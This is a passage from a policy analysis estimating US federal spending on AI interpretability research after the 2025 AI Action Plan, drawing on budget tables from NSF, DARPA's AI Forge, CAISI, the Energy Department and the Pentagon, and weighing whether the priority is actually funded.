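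The mission's published work, however, is about using AI rather than explaining it. In February 2026 the Energy Department listed 26 challenges in energy, basic science and national security. UW–Madison News' *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI* (2026) reports awards that July on subjects from fusion to critical minerals. The White House's web page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the mission as 15 agencies working with companies and national laboratories on pressing problems, and does not mention interpretability.

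Some teams may do interpretability research as part of other work. Physicists who train a model to predict when a fusion plasma will become unstable would like to know which patterns the model relies on, and DARPA's first AI Forge agenda suggested this use of interpretability. But no published budget gives a figure for such work, so the estimate can't include it. The Action Plan gave the Energy Department only one task related to interpretability, which was taking part in the hackathon.

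Whether the Genesis Mission runs on new money is also disputed. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. NSTC lists it among the participants in federal computing research but gives no figure for it in its tables. The public record doesn't show whether IARPA is funding interpretability. It could be, since intelligence analysts need to know when to trust a model, and officials from intelligence agencies attended the workshop that shaped AI Forge.

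### The July 2025 budget law

The July 2025 law was a reconciliation act, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. It contains at least three sums for AI, which add up to $515 million:

- $150 million for the Energy Department to clean and organise scientific data so that AI systems can use it.
- $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to speed up its national security work with AI.
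- $250 million for the Pentagon to advance the "artificial intelligence ecosystem".

This is new money, but none of it is set aside for interpretability. President Trump signed the law 19 days before the White House published the Action Plan, so the priority cannot have caused the funding. The data money has another purpose, and the nuclear agency's money is for using AI. Only the wording for the Pentagon's $250 million would easily cover a grant to study how models work.

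Interpretability is unlikely to get a large share of the rest of the Pentagon's money from the law, given how the Pentagon plans to spend it. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a set of budget tables from the renamed Defense Department, shows $65.5 billion from the law for research and development in fiscal 2026. Of that, $49.5 million, less than a tenth of one per cent, is for basic research, and $782 million is for applied research. Most university work on interpretability would belong in one of those two categories, but nearly all the money goes to later stages such as prototypes.

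### AI research across the government

NSTC counts research programmes mainly about AI separately from the AI portions of other computing programmes, and the table adds the two together. The Energy Department's row excludes the National Nuclear Security Administration.

| AI research ($ millions) | 2024, actual | 2025, estimate | 2026, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Energy Department | 408 | 560 | 449 |
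| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 |
| NIST | 52 | 56 | 54 |
| All agencies | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The White House proposed cutting total AI research spending by a third in fiscal 2026. NSTC notes that agencies usually spend more on high-priority subjects than the president requests, and Congress rejected most of the NSF cut, so the last column shows the administration's intentions rather than actual spending.

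NSTC published these figures in May 2026 and wrote that the request "supports the priorities outlined in America's AI Action Plan". But the request is older than the plan, so it can be consistent with the priority without being a response to it.

The NSTC names interpretability in the same words as the White House's September 2025 memo. Interpretability appears within one of six focus areas for AI research, alongside defences against cyberattacks and data leaks, and has no budget line.

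The DARPA row matters most for the argument that DARPA can pay for the priority by itself. The White House requested 25% less for AI research at the agency, while its request for DARPA's electronics research rose from $731 million to $1,001 million. The Pentagon prepared that request before the Action Plan, and Congress may have changed how the money was divided. Still, DARPA entered the year planning less AI research, so AI Forge had to compete with other AI projects for money from a smaller budget.

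NSF's AI spending rose 52% between 2024 and 2025 by NSF's count and only 8% by NSTC's. NSTC's 2025 figure is an estimate and could have missed later changes in NSF's plans, but such a large difference suggests that much of the increase was relabelling. It is therefore risky to treat growth in NSF's AI total as growth in interpretability funding.

### Who holds what

The table lists each documented sum that could pay for interpretability, with the kind of money it is.

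| Holder | Amount ($ millions) | Year | Interpretability named? | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA and NSF, AI Forge | No total; up to 1.5 per project in the first round | From June 2026 | Yes | Announced without a total, paid from existing funds |
| NSF, interpretability grants and the Deep Inference Fabric | About 10 a year, estimated | 2024 | No budget line | Existing funds |
| NSF, all AI work | 655 | 2027 request | Yes, among many aims | Requested, down from 965 in 2025 |
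| CAISI | Up to 10 | 2026 | No | A ceiling within NIST's AI budget |
| CAISI | 27 | 2027 request | No | Requested as an increase of about 16 |
| Energy Department, AI research | 560 | 2025 | No | Existing funds |
| Energy Department, scientific data | 150 | July 2025 law | No | Appropriated for another purpose |
| Nuclear agency, AI for its missions | 115 | July 2025 law | No | Appropriated for another purpose |
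| Pentagon, "AI ecosystem" | 250 | July 2025 law | No | Appropriated, with a very broad purpose |
| IARPA | Not published | – | – | Unknown |

Congress did not appropriate money for interpretability by name to any holder. AI Forge is the only holder with a programme that names interpretability and accepts proposals for it, and it has no published total. The rows can't be added up to get a total for interpretability, because some of the sums overlap and most of the money pays for other things.

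### A low and a high estimate

The estimate covers annual federal spending on interpretability above the level before the Action Plan. It includes redirected money, because researchers can use it like any other money, but excludes relabelled money.

| Source ($ millions a year) | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | 0.5 | 10.0 | Low: three projects at $750,000, with two-ninths of the money for interpretability. High: ten projects at $3 million, with a third for interpretability. |
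| NSF's ordinary grants | 0 | 3.4 | Low: no change. High: interpretability's share of the computer science directorate's $342 million for AI rises from 2% to 3%. |
| CAISI | 0 | 1.0 | Low: nothing. High: a tenth of its $10 million, none of which it spent on interpretability before. |
| Pentagon's $250 million | 0 | 5.0 | Low: nothing. High: 2% goes to interpretability, the same share as in NSF's AI grants, all in one year. |
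| Energy Department and IARPA | 0 | 0 | No documented spending. |
| Total | 0.5 | 19.4 | |

The project sizes for AI Forge come from DARPA's June 2026 notice. The low share is interpretability's part of the second research agenda, and the high share is its part of the first.

The high case probably overstates AI Forge's contribution, since the first round capped projects at $1.5 million. The best guess, $2.5 million to $5 million, is what AI Forge would likely spend on interpretability with that cap. It includes no new money from the other sources, because there is no evidence that any of them has spent more on interpretability since July 2025. DARPA hasn't announced any AI Forge awards either, so the extra spending to date could be zero.

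Even the low case may be too optimistic. By mid-September 2026, NSF had committed 22% less money than it had a year earlier. If interpretability grants shrank in proportion, the field lost roughly $2 million at NSF, four times what it gains from AI Forge in the low case. NSF has until September 2027 to make up the shortfall.

Very little of this money is new. AI Forge's funding is redirected, because Congress set DARPA's 2026 budget in February, four months before the programme began. That budget was based on a request the Pentagon wrote before the Action Plan. NSF's budget fell, so any extra interpretability grants there must have displaced something else. The high estimate of new money is therefore $6 million, with $1 million from CAISI and $5 million from the Pentagon's $250 million, and the low estimate is zero. The high estimate is generous, since CAISI had the same $10 million ceiling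 in 2024 and the Pentagon's share is a guess about money that nobody has publicly linked to interpretability.

The estimate leaves out the computing power and model credits that companies contribute to AI Forge. They aren't federal spending, and DARPA has not put a value on them.

### How large is that?

CAISI's entire $10 million ceiling is about 0.2% of the $4.9 billion cut to NSF that the White House first proposed, as Axios reported in May 2025. The high estimate for interpretability, $19 million, is 0.4% of that cut. Congress stopped the cut, so a fairer comparison may be with the money that did not reach researchers. NSF probably committed about $1.8 billion less in fiscal 2026 than in 2025, and the high estimate would replace about 1% of that difference.

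Interpretability funding is also small beside the administration's other science programmes. *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026) describes NSF's X-Labs as a $1.5 billion initiative. Spread evenly over six years, that is $250 million a year, about 13 times the high estimate. NSF has published no total for its share of AI Forge, which may come from the same directorate.

Open Philanthropy and NSF planned to spend about $20 million on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, slightly more than the high estimate, though this was not an annual sum and went mostly to robustness research. The programme shows that one private funder and one agency could together plan work on this scale and state its cost in advance.

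### Is the priority unfunded?

The argument that the priority is unfunded starts with the table, which shows that Congress has not appropriated any money for it by name. On the route that the Federation of American Scientists sketched, interpretability has passed the naming stage and part of the next, since NSF's 2027 budget request mentions it, but it has not reached an appropriation. DARPA wrote in June 2026 that the challenges AI Forge covers are "underfunded and under-explored" because they have no immediate commercial payoff.

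Defenders answer that DARPA doesn't need a new budget line because it starts and stops programmes within a flexible budget. Once a priority is named, they say, a programme manager can move money to it, so the lack of an appropriation doesn't show that the work will go unfunded.

The dates support the defenders on one important point, that a new budget line for interpretability would have been slower. The first budget request the White House could write after the Action Plan was for fiscal 2027, and Congress still has not passed a full-year law for that year. If the administration had relied on a new line, researchers would have received nothing from it by December 2026, and the stopgap law would probably have blocked the programme. DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026, just over ten months after the plan, and closed its first call for proposals before the end of the year.

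The rules on moving money within the Pentagon also fit the defenders' account, at least for a small programme. Under the explanatory statement for the 2026 defence law, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, the Pentagon normally has to go back to the committees to shift more than $15 million in research funds. AI Forge's likely cost of $7.5 million to $15 million a year is within that limit. For a programme twice as large, the Pentagon would normally have to go back to the committees unless DARPA could fund it within a single broad budget line such as Emerging Opportunities. DARPA's flexibility can therefore explain how a small programme could start quickly, but it is a less convincing explanation for a large one.

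DARPA launched AI Forge quickly, but sixteen months after the Action Plan, no university is publicly known to have received money from it. DARPA can also end the programme as easily as it started it, without a vote in Congress. The money was redirected from other projects, which would matter to researchers who lost funding, but nobody outside DARPA can tell which projects those were.

The defenders' case is much weaker on the amount of money, because a few million dollars a year is not a major investment by federal standards. In the week the plan came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* described it as "a call for major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness. Nine months later the group led the letter asking House appropriators to fund interpretability and other AI work at NIST, so it seems to have concluded that the money would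 not come without a request.

DARPA also argues that a small public sum can attract a larger private one. It wants AI Forge to "de-risk" the research by having universities test uncertain ideas until companies find them worth paying for. This approach has worked for DARPA in other fields, and the companies have far more money than any agency. The argument is less persuasive for interpretability, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind already employ teams in the field and have recently chosen shorter-term work. Companies may adopt monitoring tools from AI Forge, but the programme gives them no obvious reason to return to trying to explain models completely.

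The priority is unfunded in the sense that neither the White House nor Congress has added money for it, though at least one agency will pay for the work. The fiscal 2027 request is the best evidence of this, because the White House wrote it knowing that interpretability was a priority. It asked for the same $655 million for AI at NSF as the year before, and for more money at CAISI to test models. It also sought a large increase for Pentagon research and development as a whole, but the Department of War's tables show basic research falling 9% and applied research falling 15% from the amounts enacted for 2026. DARPA's budget would grow by 17%, which would let the agency expand AI Forge if it chooses to.
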